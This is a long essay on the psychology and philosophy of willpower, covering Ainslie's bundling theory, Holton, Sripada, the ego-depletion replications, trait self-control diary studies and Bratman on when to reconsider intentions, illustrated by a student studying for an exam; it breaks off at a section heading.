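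This helps Ainslie answer an objection from Holton, who thinks that a smoker reasoning in Ainslie's way must believe that he will quit for good if he resists this cigarette and never quit if he doesn't. Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe either. Resisting the first cigarette may prove little, since later ones may be harder to refuse, and many smokers quit only after several failed attempts. Holton is right to doubt both beliefs, but over a long series of choices a person needs only to think that giving in now makes later failures somewhat more likely.

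### Personal rules and the evidence for them

People often express the series as a rule, such as "I study every evening." The student can allow exceptions without ruining the rule, as long as they can't come up too often. She can safely take her birthday off, but not every evening she feels tired, because she feels tired most evenings. In borderline cases, she has to argue with herself about whether an exception is legitimate, and she may later decide that she was fooling herself.

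When a rule is completely credible, the temptation to break it may not arise. Ainslie cites research in which Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath reported no urge to smoke that day, but strong urges at other times. Massin and Gauchot would put such cases down to habit. Ainslie answers that a habit of this kind depends less on how often someone has repeated it than on how rarely she has lapsed without an excuse. Missing a run because of a storm does little harm, but missing one because she didn't feel like it can undo months of running. A routine such as dressing in a certain order isn't vulnerable to lapses in this way.

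The theory has little direct experimental support. Rats become more patient when they choose between series of rewards, as the theory predicts. People do too, but the effects have been small, which Ainslie attributes to short series and small rewards. In these experiments the researchers tied the choices together, so the results don't show that people do this on their own.

One experiment looked for self-prediction by giving two hundred adults long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Before the first, they said how much they intended to do, how much they expected to do, and how much they thought they would revise those figures before the second. They showed little awareness that their first performance would predict their second. Ainslie points out that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they may not have treated their intentions as resolutions. His objection is reasonable,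 but it leaves his theory without the support he needed. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), he concedes that bundling "has gotten amazingly little recognition" for something supposedly central to intending.

### Is one lapse a cause or only a sign?

Michael Bratman objected that one lapse is only evidence about later choices. If the student is the sort of person who will study tomorrow, she will still be that person after a game tonight. Playing might reflect badly on her character, but refraining wouldn't improve it. He also denied that her successive selves are in a true prisoner's dilemma, because Friday's self has no motive to punish Thursday's for cheating.

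The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone, or take it along with an open box containing a thousand pounds. A reliable predictor has already put a million pounds in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking only the closed box is a sign that the million is there, but it can't put the money there. Arló-Costa (2005), in *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, examines whether Ainslie's theory can solve this problem.

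Ainslie replies that retaliation isn't necessary. If Thursday's lapse makes the student expect on Friday that she will give in later, she has less reason to hold out, and the result is the same as if Friday's self were punishing Thursday's. This also answers the point about evidence. On Friday the student remembers the lapse, and if she now expects to fail, studying seems less worthwhile. The lapse is then a cause of what she does next as well as a sign of it, because it has changed her incentives.

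Some research on relapse fits the idea that people treat a lapse as a precedent. People who give in after a period of abstinence often suddenly lose confidence, which psychologists call the abstinence violation effect. In one experiment, alcoholics felt cravings when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. But they may have felt them because they expected alcohol to make them crave more, so this result doesn't show that they were treating the drink as a precedent.

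Ainslie's favourite evidence is a thought experiment by John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Refusing this one seems pointless. It seems just as pointless if the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, because one cigarette will do no harm. Ainslie concludes that her choice normally matters as a precedent for later ones.

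That seems right, but it doesn't answer Bratman. Because the angel fixes the future, the cigarette is neither a sign nor a cause of what happens later, so the case can't show which of those roles mattered. The case doesn't count against Holton either, because the angel has given the smoker important new information, and Holton doesn't expect people to ignore that.

### When rules become rigid

If each choice sets a precedent, failures do too. Ainslie describes a student who means to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She may shrug it off or take it as a sign of how shy she is in general. In the second case, another failure would also hurt her confidence in other situations. To protect that confidence, she decides that "I can't talk in class" is a fact about herself and stops testing whether it is true.

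Successes can restrict a person as well. Someone who has kept a rule for months may follow it when it no longer makes sense, because breaking it would put the whole record in doubt. The student might sit at her desk with flu, learning nothing, for fear that a night in bed would count as a lapse. The belief that makes tonight's choice important also makes exceptions frightening and failures more damaging. Ainslie compares how precedents accumulate to how old economies and bureaucracies become rigid.

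### Why would someone try to resist her strongest desire?

Many philosophers accept Davidson's principle that people who act freely and intentionally do what they most want to do. In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) shows that this principle seems to make willpower either impossible or unnecessary. If a student most wants to play rather than study, she will play, and she won't try to stop herself, because stopping is not what she most wants. If she most wants to study, she will study and has no need to stop herself from playing.

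Precautions don't raise this puzzle. On Sunday she wanted to study more than she wanted to play, so she had a motive to put the console away. At seven on Thursday, she wants to play more than she wants to study.

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argue that people don't intentionally resist temptation when they most want to give in. In their example, Frog and Toad are eating cookies and most want to carry on. They then find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat, and the desire fades. Thoughts like this may come from temperament or earlier training, but Frog and Toad don't summon them in order to stop eating. Sripada objects that resisting feels like doing something. People tell themselves to fight an urge, which would be odd if they had no way of obeying.

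Alfred Mele thinks people can intentionally resist a temptation, but only by doing something they can do while giving in to it. In his example, Ian is watching golf on television but thinks he ought to be painting a shed. Ian can't paint while he watches, but he can tell himself to get up. So he can give himself the order even though he most wants to keep watching, and the order may change what he wants. Mele explains Ian's motive by what Ian happens to be attending to, such as the pleasant thought of surprising his wife with a painted shed. Sripada objects that exercising willpower usually involves taking a broader view, not focusing on another attractive detail.

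He also thinks that Mele's account can't cover someone who never begins to give in. Mike, for example, has been terrified of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. He is sitting on his boss's sofa when her Labrador comes in and starts pawing at his legs. For several minutes he wants to run away more than anything else, but he forces himself to stay. On Mele's view, either Mike must start to flee before he can stop himself, or the case is misdescribed.

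### A divided mind

Sripada's solution is to divide the mind into two systems that produce desires. The deliberative system weighs reasons and judges what to do. The emotional system, which includes fears, hunger and cravings, reacts quickly to particular things, and its desires persist even when the person judges that she shouldn't act on them. Only the deliberative system can activate willpower.

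Whether Mike tries to resist therefore depends only on the motives in his deliberative system, where the wish to impress his boss is stronger than anything opposing it. His fear may be stronger still, but it doesn't count towards that decision. It might affect the outcome by overwhelming his attempt, or by making him run before he has time to think. He might also judge that resisting would be too unpleasant and too likely to fail to be worth trying.

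This explains why Mike tries, but not how a weaker desire could defeat a stronger one. Sripada compares willpower to a forklift. A man who wants to raise a heavy load presses a button, and the machine supplies the force. Similarly, the desire to stay on the sofa only has to start the process that suppresses the urge to run. If a drug weakened that process, Mike would want to stay just as much and try just as hard, but he might fail. If so, the strengths of his two desires don't settle what he will do.

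Sripada supports this with brain-imaging studies in which people looked at frightening or disgusting pictures. A cue before each picture told them to look passively or to reduce their reaction, for instance by viewing the scene as a detached observer. When people reduced their reaction, greater activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex was associated with less activity in regions involved in emotion. Because they did this only when told to, they must have done it intentionally. This is good evidence against Kennett and Smith's claim that such control is always passive. But these people had no strong desire to stay upset, so the studies don't show that anyone can overcome their strongest desire.

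Sripada uses the example of exposure therapy, in which people with phobias stay close to what they fear until the fear weakens. He describes a man with a fear of heights whose distress stays near 70 or 80 on a 100-point scale for most of an hour at a time. The man isn't allowed to calm himself down, yet he doesn't retreat. Sripada infers that the man's strongest desire throughout is to retreat. The distress rating can't establish this, because it measures how bad he feels, not whether he wants to leave more than he wants to be cured. Someone who holds that people always act on their strongest desire will say that by staying he showed which desire was stronger. To settle the matter, researchers would need a measure of a desire's strength that didn't rely on what the person ended up doing.

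Ainslie would explain some of these cases without dividing the mind. He thinks people weigh a close choice several times, with somewhat different results each time. The student's wish to study may be stronger for a moment, long enough for her to push the game out of her mind, and then again a minute later. Over the evening, it would look as though a weaker desire had held off a stronger one. In *“Eyes open” self-control*, Ainslie also argues that self-prediction requires neither a separately motivated will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. But random variation helps only when the contest is close, and the contest between Mike's fear and his resolution doesn't sound close.

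Sripada thinks that dividing the mind also explains why people use willpower to support their judgement and never to support a temptation. He says nobody struggles to suppress a powerful urge to diet so that he can eat some cake. This may not always be true. Ainslie holds that suppression can also serve short-term desires, and a student in the middle of a match may well push away the thought of her exam. Sripada also has difficulty explaining strong-willed akrasia, as in the student who grimly finishes her gaming tournament, because he would have to say that something other than willpower keeps her playing. Holton can explain her case because he thinks willpower protects resolutions, whether or not the person still agrees with them.

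### What would separate the three accounts?

All three accounts could be true of the same evening. The student might stop her hand on its way to the controller, remind herself that she studies every evening, and think that if she plays tonight she will probably play tomorrow. Holton accepts that seeing a choice as decisive can motivate a person to use her willpower, and Ainslie accepts that suppression can protect a rule from a passing urge. Sripada counts Holton's account as a kind of divided-mind theory because it too limits which motives can trigger willpower.

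The accounts compete when someone offers one as the whole explanation. If Ainslie's is complete, a student who studies is still choosing what she values most, once she counts the later evenings. Holton and Sripada think she also needs an ability that isn't itself a desire. Holton would advise her not to weigh up the evening at all, while Ainslie would advise her to weigh it up as part of a series of such evenings.

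An experimenter could test that advice by messaging people at the moment of temptation. She would remind one group of their resolution, ask a second what giving in now would mean for the coming weeks, and tell a third to hold back the urge. If the question led to more lapses than the reminder, the result would favour Holton. If the question led to the fewest lapses, especially among people who expected many similar temptations, the result would favour Ainslie.

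It would also help to study temptations where people know that their choice can't affect or predict any later one. Ainslie's mechanism should stop working in these cases, while Holton and Sripada would expect people to be able to resist anyway. Mike's evening on the sofa looks like such a case. But Ainslie allows the stake to be as broad as self-esteem or good character, so Mike might have been testing his courage. Unless researchers ask people beforehand what they think is at stake, almost any act of resistance can be made to fit Ainslie's theory.

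Brain research gives Sripada and Holton some support. In two experiments that Ainslie cites, researchers used magnetic stimulation to alter activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the top and side of the frontal lobes. This changed how often people chose the larger, later reward, but not how much they valued either option. So a person's choices can apparently change while her valuations stay the same, although in these experiments the change came from magnetic stimulation rather than an effort of will.

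Ainslie regards activity in this area as a sign of suppression, and predicts that successful resolve should reduce the need for it. In an experiment where men could wait a few seconds for a more appealing erotic picture, the area was less active when they had committed themselves to waiting than when they had to hold out with both options open. However, the experimenters enforced that commitment. To see whether a personal rule has the same effect, Ainslie suggests studying people whose rules apply only at certain times, such as those who don't eat meat on Fridays, and tempting them on different days. Low activity on Fridays would suggest that they weren't suppressing anything. It would not show whether they were thinking about all the Fridays to come or had stopped asking themselves whether to eat meat.

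## Whether resisting by effort runs out, and how much it matters

Suppose the student gets through Thursday evening by effort. Every few minutes she thinks of the game, pushes the thought away and goes back to chapter three. On Friday she will have to do the same, and she might wonder whether Thursday's effort has left her with less strength to do it.

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed that every act of self-control draws on one limited store, so resisting now makes it harder to resist soon afterwards. They called this effect ego depletion. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) explain that the name was a homage to Freud, who thought the self was partly made of energy.

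### Radishes and chocolate

Baumeister's group asked 67 students to skip a meal and come to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some students found cookies and radishes on the table and were told to eat only the radishes. Others could eat the chocolate, and a third group saw no food. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. The experimenters had made the puzzles impossible to solve because they wanted to see how long people would keep trying.

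Students who had eaten radishes gave up after about 8 minutes. Those who had eaten chocolate lasted about 19 minutes, and those who had seen no food about 21.

*Ego depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) reported three more experiments alongside this one. People who had made a meaningful personal choice also gave up sooner on a later task, people who had hidden their emotions solved fewer anagrams, and people who had done a task needing a lot of self-regulation became more passive. The group concluded that choosing, acting and resisting may all draw on "a common inner resource". If so, being polite to a rude customer that afternoon could use up the willpower the student needs for studying.

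Hundreds of experiments followed, most with the same design. One group does a demanding task and another does an easy version of it, then both do a second task that needs self-control. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 83 such studies, containing 198 tests. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives the average effect as d = 0.62. With an effect that size, if half of rested students studied on a given evening, only about 27% of depleted students would.

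### The replications

Evan Carter and Michael McCullough checked Hagger's data for publication bias and found that the small studies showed much bigger effects than the large ones. A small study has to find a big effect to reach statistical significance, so some small studies with weaker results had probably gone unpublished. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* quotes their conclusion that the corrected effect was not "meaningfully different from zero", and according to *Cognitive Reserve?* one correction made it slightly negative.

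Corrections like these rest on assumptions about which studies are missing. A better check is to run a large experiment and publish the result whatever it is. Hagger, whose earlier analysis had given the theory its best support, led one in 2016 with 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. The estimated effect was 0.04, and the data were consistent with effects from about −0.07 to 0.15.

The people in the demanding group had watched words appear on a screen and pressed a key if a word contained an "e", unless another vowel was next to the "e" or one letter away. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, doubted that this used much self-control, because it left out the habit-building step in Baumeister's original version. There, people crossed out every "e" on a page until they did it by habit before they got the complicated rule, so they had to keep overriding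 the habit.

Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs had approved the task beforehand, but in a reply quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* they said that they had meant only "Sure, go ahead" and not that it was a definitive test. They promised to run a better one. (In a response to critics, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, pointed out that their own earlier estimate of 0.62 had already shrunk to nearly zero after correction.)

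*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reported the test Vohs had promised. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, the participating laboratories rated them, and independent statisticians did the main analysis. Twenty laboratories used the letter task with the habit restored, followed by unsolvable puzzles. Another sixteen had people write a story, either freely or without using certain letters, and then answer questions that required careful estimation. Altogether, 3,531 people took part.

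The effect was 0.06 and not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of roughly 0.30, the size the team had expected. The analysis left out 30% of the participants under rules fixed in advance, mostly for making too many errors on the letter task, not being native speakers, or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and was significant.

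These two results differ less than they seem to. Chance can easily move the estimate by 0.08 in either direction with about 2,460 people, and by a little under 0.07 with 3,531. Both results are therefore consistent with a very small effect, but not with one anywhere near 0.62.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the experiment is inconclusive because doubts remain about what its tasks measured. But Vohs's team picked tasks that were common in the earlier experiments, so if those doubts rule out its results, they also rule out many of the results that support depletion.

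The best large-scale evidence for depletion comes from Dang, who criticised the 2016 task. In 2021 he and colleagues in 12 laboratories tested 1,775 people, using a long run of colour words printed in mismatched colours as the demanding task. They found a statistically significant effect of 0.10 standard deviations, which would lower the student's chance of studying from 50% to about 46%.

### Were the tasks too short?

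Experimental sessions usually last less than an hour, and a defender of depletion can say that a few minutes of crossing out letters is not comparable to a hard day. Baumeister has argued that longer and more demanding first tasks produce clearer effects.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in 2020, in four preregistered experiments with 686 people. People felt they had worked very hard on the demanding task. They then did the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word while ignoring the word itself. They settled for less evidence before pressing a key, but they were no worse at ignoring the word. They seem to have cared less about getting the answers right, while still being able to do so. This gives defenders some support, since the harder task did change behaviour, but the result is odd if effort uses up the ability to inhibit.

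The theory has also changed. Baumeister and Vohs now think that people start saving energy well before it runs out, but will still use it if the task matters enough or if they expect to recover soon. This explains why tired people often do well when they have a good reason. It also makes the theory harder to test, because someone who does well after a hard task may be using her reserves. To show that a store of energy exists, the theory's defenders would need to measure what is in it, or find a point beyond which no incentive helps.

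One popular alternative, reported by Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton in 2010, was that willpower runs out only for people who think it does. In *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023) note that the original experiment had only 60 participants and call its statistical evidence shaky. Vohs and colleagues also measured these beliefs and found that the beliefs made no detectable difference.

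### Effort as a choice

A person can also stop making an effort because it no longer seems worth it, without having run out of anything. Hofmann and Inzlicht describe a theory, published by Amitai Shenhav and colleagues in 2013, in which people weigh the expected benefits of controlling themselves against the cost of the effort. The psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in the same year that much of this cost is the value of whatever else a person could be doing with her attention. A simple version is:

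net value = (chance of success × value of success) − cost of effort + value of anything else she can do meanwhile

The brain is supposed to work this out quickly and without any conscious arithmetic, and then choose whichever level of effort comes out highest.

At nine in the evening, the student has one difficult section left to read. Understanding it is worth 100 units to her. If she lets her eyes drift over the page, she has a 20% chance of understanding it. Concentrating moderately raises the chance to 60%, but the effort takes away 15 units. Concentrating as hard as she can raises it to 70%, but takes away 40 units. If her phone is on the desk, she can also chat to friends, which is worth 30 units, but only when she isn't concentrating.

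| | Drifting | Moderate effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone in another room | 20 | **45** | 30 |
| Phone on the desk | **50** | 45 | 30 |
| Phone on the desk, and the section is worth 300 | 90 | 165 | **170** |

With the phone in another room, she concentrates moderately. With the phone on the desk, she drifts, although she is no more tired and studying is no harder. If she learns that the section is certain to be on the exam, and so is worth 300, she concentrates as hard as she can. Someone who saw only the second case might well say her willpower had run out.

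This theory predicts that raising the stakes should bring the effort back, which a simple store doesn't predict. In 2003 Mark Muraven and Elisaveta Slessareva reported that people who had done a depleting task performed as well as those who hadn't when they had a strong enough reason. That result fits the theory, but it comes from the same series of small experiments whose main effect later shrank, and the revised depletion theory also predicts it.

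The cost-benefit theory can also become too flexible, because its defenders can say that the cost was high if the student stops or that the benefit was high if she carries on. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the cost separately, for instance by finding how much they have to pay someone to do a hard version of a task instead of an easy one. Hofmann and Inzlicht add the complication that people sometimes seek out effort and find things more meaningful because they took work. A student who enjoys a hard chapter may count some of the effort as a benefit.

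### After a whole day of mental work

Everyone in these disputes accepts that people get tired. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed noticeably more of these long jumps after the first half hour.

More recent experiments have tried to copy a working day. In one by Bastien Blain, Guillaume Hollard and Mathias Pessiglione (2016), people did demanding memory and task-switching exercises for more than six hours, and occasionally chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. As the day went on, they chose the smaller, sooner sum more often, and part of the prefrontal cortex became less active during those choices. People who did easy exercises, or spent the day reading and playing games, showed no such change.

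In 2022 Antonius Wiehler, Pessiglione and colleagues ran a similar study with forty people and also measured chemicals in the brain. Those given the harder work ended the day with more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Glutamate is a signalling chemical that can do harm if it builds up, so the group suggested that self-control becomes harder as the brain tries to limit the build-up. On this account fatigue is a real physical change that makes effort harder to exert, rather than a fuel running out.

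The group was small, though, and the scans can't show that glutamate caused the impatient choices. Choosing between sums of money is also very different from resisting the urge to play a game. Six hours of hard exercises may make people bored and annoyed as well as tired.

These experiments don't support the original form of ego depletion, which was about short acts of self-control. Koi (2026) observes in *Attention and self-control* that evidence for a drained store has been hard to distinguish from the ordinary effect of fatigue on thinking. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among people who said they felt more fatigued. The task may have depleted only those people, or tired people may do worse at the next task whatever made them tired.

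The difference between these theories matters less to the student than it might seem. She will probably find chapter three harder after a day of lectures than on a free Saturday. But she has little reason to think that turning down a biscuit at four will leave her unable to study that evening. If she feels drained at seven, she could check whether the phone is on the desk.

### Do successful people resist more?

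Even if effort never ran out, it might not be how people reach their goals. Trait self-control, a person's lasting tendency to act in line with long-term goals, is different from state self-control, the effort of resisting a particular urge in the moment.

Terrie Moffitt and colleagues followed about a thousand New Zealanders from birth to the age of 32. Those whom parents, teachers and others had rated as more self-controlled in childhood were healthier and better off as adults, and fewer of them had criminal convictions, even after the researchers allowed for intelligence and social class. People with more self-control may do well because they resist temptation more often or more successfully.

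Inzlicht and Roberts (2024), in *The fable of state self-control*, argue that this assumption is wrong. People who score high on trait self-control seem to resist temptation less often than others. Raising people's state self-control doesn't reliably improve their lives in the long run, and people whose trait self-control improves often return to where they started.

Malte Friese and colleagues (2017) reviewed 33 studies of self-control training, in which people practise small acts of control, such as brushing their teeth with their non-dominant hand, in the hope of getting better at self-control generally. The average gain was modest, with an effect size of 0.30, and corrections for publication bias reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.24.

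Inzlicht and Roberts think the trait's name has misled psychologists. The trait overlaps heavily with conscientiousness, a broad feature of personality that includes being organised and hard-working. In *Conscientiousness, not willpower, is a reliable predictor of success* (Yates, 2024), they ask what would have happened if psychologists had called the trait "planfulness". Nobody would then have assumed that people with a lot of it spend their days fighting urges.

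### What questionnaires and laboratory tasks measure

Researchers usually measure self-control as a trait with a questionnaire. The Brief Self-Control Scale has 13 statements, such as "I am good at resisting temptation", and people rate how well each describes them from 1 to 5. To measure self-control in action, researchers use tasks like the Stroop, and record how much people slow down or how many errors they make when a color word is printed in ink of a different color.

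Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern (2011) combined 282 samples and found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between self-control questionnaires and laboratory tests of executive function, which include the Stroop. Inzlicht recalled in an interview with Inverse that psychologists used to think people who made few errors on such tests had great self-control.

One problem is that the tasks rank people inconsistently. The Stroop task became popular because it slows almost everybody, which also means that people don't differ much. Suppose most people are between 60 and 90 milliseconds slower on mismatched words, and a person's own figure moves by 20 milliseconds from week to week. Someone near the top of the ranking one week could easily be in the middle the next. Koi cites evidence that people's scores on such tasks have limited consistency when they are retested and don't predict self-control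 outside the laboratory very well.

However, inconsistency can't explain all of the gap. If two measures are noisy, the correlation a researcher observes is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

where a reliability of 1 means no noise. Say the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and the task 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 would then show up as about 0.33. Working backwards, an observed 0.1 implies a true correlation of only about 0.15. So even perfect tests would probably show that the two measures have little in common.

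This makes sense because the two measure different things. In the Stroop task, an experimenter tells people the goal and asks them to try hard for a few minutes, so it measures how well a person can hold back a response when she wants to. The questionnaire asks how she usually behaves over months, when nobody is telling her what to do, and her answer depends on her habits, plans, friends and whether she keeps a console in the bedroom. A student might do badly at naming ink colours quickly and still study every evening.

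The questionnaire has weaknesses as well. People may flatter themselves, and someone who has always got good grades may conclude that she is disciplined. The scores may therefore predict success partly because they reflect past success.

### A week of reported temptations

A 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann, Baumeister and two colleagues examined how often people resist desires in ordinary life. For a week, 205 adults in Germany carried a device that beeped seven times a day. At each beep they reported whether they had recently felt a desire, how much it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had given in.

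Resisting usually worked. People acted on about 17% of the desires they tried to resist and about 70% of those they didn't. But people with high trait self-control reported fewer conflicts between desires and goals, and resisted less often. Inzlicht and Friese say in *Willpower is overrated* that this finding surprised many psychologists at the time.

Later diary studies suggested that resistance was less effective. In one that Inzlicht and Friese describe, people succeeded on fewer than half of the occasions when they tried to resist. In another, Marina Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) followed 159 students for a week and then asked at the end of term how well they had done on their goals. Students who had felt more temptations had made less progress, but resisting more was not associated with greater progress.

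In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four diary datasets with 559 people and 32,049 reports. They looked at how strongly each desire conflicted with a goal, whereas earlier work had mostly counted conflicts. People with higher trait self-control had weaker conflicts. They were no less likely than others to act on desires that conflicted with a goal (the estimate was −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.16 to 0.10), but they were more likely to act on desires that didn't (0.24, from 0.10 to 0.39).

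Wenzel and colleagues call this strategic indulgence, and cite a study of American college students as another example. Those with high grades went to as many sports matches as everyone else, but did more of their studying on days without a match. The student could likewise play her game all Saturday afternoon, when it won't hurt her exam.

The evidence for strategic indulgence isn't very firm. The researchers had already explored two of the four datasets before writing down their prediction. In those two, the trait had a clear link with strategic indulgence (0.32), but in the other two the link was weaker (0.11) and could have been due to chance. One of the four datasets comes from the students Milyavskaya and Inzlicht had already studied, so the reanalysis is only partly new evidence about who feels conflict.

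The finding about conflicting desires also has a problem, because the researchers counted every conflict, however slight. People with high trait self-control have weaker conflicts, so less may be at stake when they give in. If so, they could be better at resisting when a lot is at stake, even though they give in as often as other people overall.

Weaker conflict also has several possible causes. These people may avoid tempting places or plan around them, like a student who works in the library. They may want their goals more, and Inzlicht and Friese cite evidence that people feel fewer temptations when they pursue a goal because they want to rather than because they think they have to. Or they may resist so quickly that they hardly notice. Wenzel and colleagues mention experiments that tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between options on a computer. People with high trait self-control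 veered less towards the tempting option and decided sooner. In a diary, they would report this as weak conflict, though it could equally be very good resistance.

### Does well-being come first?

Diary studies also suggest that self-controlled people are happier. *Yes, but are they happy?* (Hofmann, Luhmann and colleagues, 2014) found that people with high trait self-control were in a better mood even while feeling a desire, partly because their desires and goals conflicted less. Wenzel and colleagues found the same link, and weaker conflict explained more of it than strategic indulgence did.

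But feeling well may help people control themselves. Khoo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Well, Functioning Well*, tested for effects in both directions. Dolan (2025) reports in *New psychology research flips the script on happiness and self-control* that they surveyed 377 working adults in an Asian country three times, six months apart, and 1,299 in the United States three times, a month apart. They used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from each person's own ups and downs, so they could test what happens after someone feels better than she usually does.

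In both samples, people who felt better than usual at one survey reported more self-control at the next, but having more self-control than usual did not predict feeling better later.

These results are about fluctuations over months, so, as Jia stresses, they don't show that a lifetime of self-control has no effect on happiness. Something else, such as sleeping better, could also raise mood first and self-control later. And since people rated their own self-control, being in a good mood may have led them to rate it higher. *Longitudinal associations of self-control with subjective well-being and psychological well-being* reports that self-control did predict well-being among 2,539 Chinese adolescents. Both findings could be true, because teenagers with more self-control could be happier than their classmates even if a month of better self-control made none of them happier than before.

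If Khoo and colleagues are right, the student shouldn't give up sleep and friends for six weeks to prove how disciplined she is, because she would probably find it harder to study in week four.

### When effort still matters

Self-controlled people may seldom need to resist temptation, but resisting may still be what saves them when they do. Similarly, good drivers rarely brake hard, because they keep their distance and see trouble coming. A study might well find that the drivers who slam on the brakes most often have the most accidents, even though brakes help prevent accidents.

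Those occasions can be important even though they are few. An ex-smoker can avoid bars for a year and then have a friend hand her a cigarette at a wedding. A diary that covers one ordinary week will probably miss the wedding, and if it does include it, the cigarette will be only one entry among dozens about biscuits and phone calls.

Effort may also make later effort unnecessary. Holton's runner has to force himself out of bed before he gets used to rising at six. Suppose the student hates going to the library for the first two weeks and has to make herself go every evening, but by week five she picks up her bag without thinking. If researchers gave her a diary in week five, she would report very little temptation and almost no resistance. They would record that she succeeds without effort, although she might never have reached that point without those first weeks of effort. Similarly, Koi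 points out that steering oneself towards precautions takes control too, even before temptation arrives.

So far this reply is mostly an argument about what the diaries could have missed, and it doesn't restore the idea that successful people win by fighting urges all day. Researchers could test it by starting the diaries on the day people take up a new routine. If, among people who find the routine equally hard, those who make the most effort in the first two weeks feel the least temptation two months later, then effort was building the habit. If early effort makes no difference, Inzlicht and Roberts will have a much stronger case.

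## When to stick with a goal and when to give it up

On Wednesday of week three, the department emails the student that it has cancelled the exam, so she should stop studying for it. A week earlier, the only change was that at seven o'clock she badly wanted to play. She was right to keep studying then, even if she wanted to play more than she wanted to read.

Most cases are less clear. The department might halve the exam's weight, or a friend might tell her about a course she could have taken instead. If she were deciding today, she might not choose to spend six weeks on this exam, but she already decided to on Sunday. Philosophers disagree about how much the earlier decision matters, and so about when it is rational to keep an intention one would not form now.

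### Habits of reconsidering

Donald Davidson thought an earlier decision made little difference. He compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given what one currently knows. If the student turns out to have been wrong, she has no general reason to carry out her intention.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), replies that this leaves out the drawbacks of reconsidering. A person does have to reconsider when she comes to believe she can't do what she planned, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do. She has no need to reconsider when she learns of a further reason to do what she had planned. The hard cases lie in between, as when someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, or learns on the way that a string quartet is playing too. Reconsidering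 takes time and may upset other plans he has built on this one.

Sometimes a person would change her mind if she reconsidered an intention, but the gain may or may not be worth the trouble of rethinking. When it isn't, Bratman argues, she can reasonably keep an intention that she would reasonably have dropped if she had reconsidered it.

Thinking carefully each time about which case she is in would take the student as much effort as reconsidering, so people rely instead on habits that determine what makes them stop and think. Bratman judges these habits by their long-run results. If the student's habits serve her well enough overall, she is reasonable to follow them on a particular evening, even if she misses a small improvement.

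Suppose that ten times in six weeks she hears something that might improve her plan, such as a recommendation for a clearer textbook. Rethinking the plan would take her 30 minutes each time. One of the ten changes would save her three hours, and the other nine would save ten minutes each.

| When she reconsiders | Time spent rethinking | Time saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 300 minutes | 270 minutes | −30 minutes |
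| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only when the news looks important (twice, including the big one) | 60 minutes | 190 minutes | 130 minutes |

If she reconsiders only when the news looks important, she passes up eight small improvements and still comes out ahead. This habit also makes it easier for other people to rely on her. Bratman adds that someone starting a long project, such as a book, can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she won't reconsider it at every difficulty.

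### Rule-worship and reasons from nowhere

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a problem for a similar theory in ethics. Suppose someone keeps a rule only because keeping it generally has good results, but can see that breaking it would have better results this time. Smart called keeping the rule anyway "superstitious rule-worship". A student who sticks to a bad plan because she has good habits seems to make the same mistake.

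Bratman accepts the point and limits his theory to avoid it. A person has to reconsider when it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. The habits in his theory apply only when the answer isn't obvious. The exception matters a great deal to the student, because at seven, with the game loading, it may seem obvious that playing is best. If she has thought so on other evenings and regretted it, she has a reason to distrust the thought.

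If deciding to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, she could make a foolish act sensible just by deciding on it. Bratman calls this the bootstrapping problem. He argues that an intention determines which options she considers, rather than adding a reason for one of them, and that it deserves this role only because planning helps her get what she wants over time. He also requires that it was reasonable to form the intention in the first place, so she can't justify a foolish plan by having adopted it.

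Scheduling explains at most part of the stability of intentions, though a critic could also say that this stability is only a by-product of it. Anyone whose thinking takes time has to deal with questions in some order, leaving the others closed while she works on one. That may explain why the student doesn't rethink her plan during a lecture, but not why she should leave it alone on a long bus ride, when she has nothing else to think about. Bratman can point out that her classmate is relying on her, and Holton that a tired student on her way home to a games console is in a poor state to judge.

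### Will she regret giving in?

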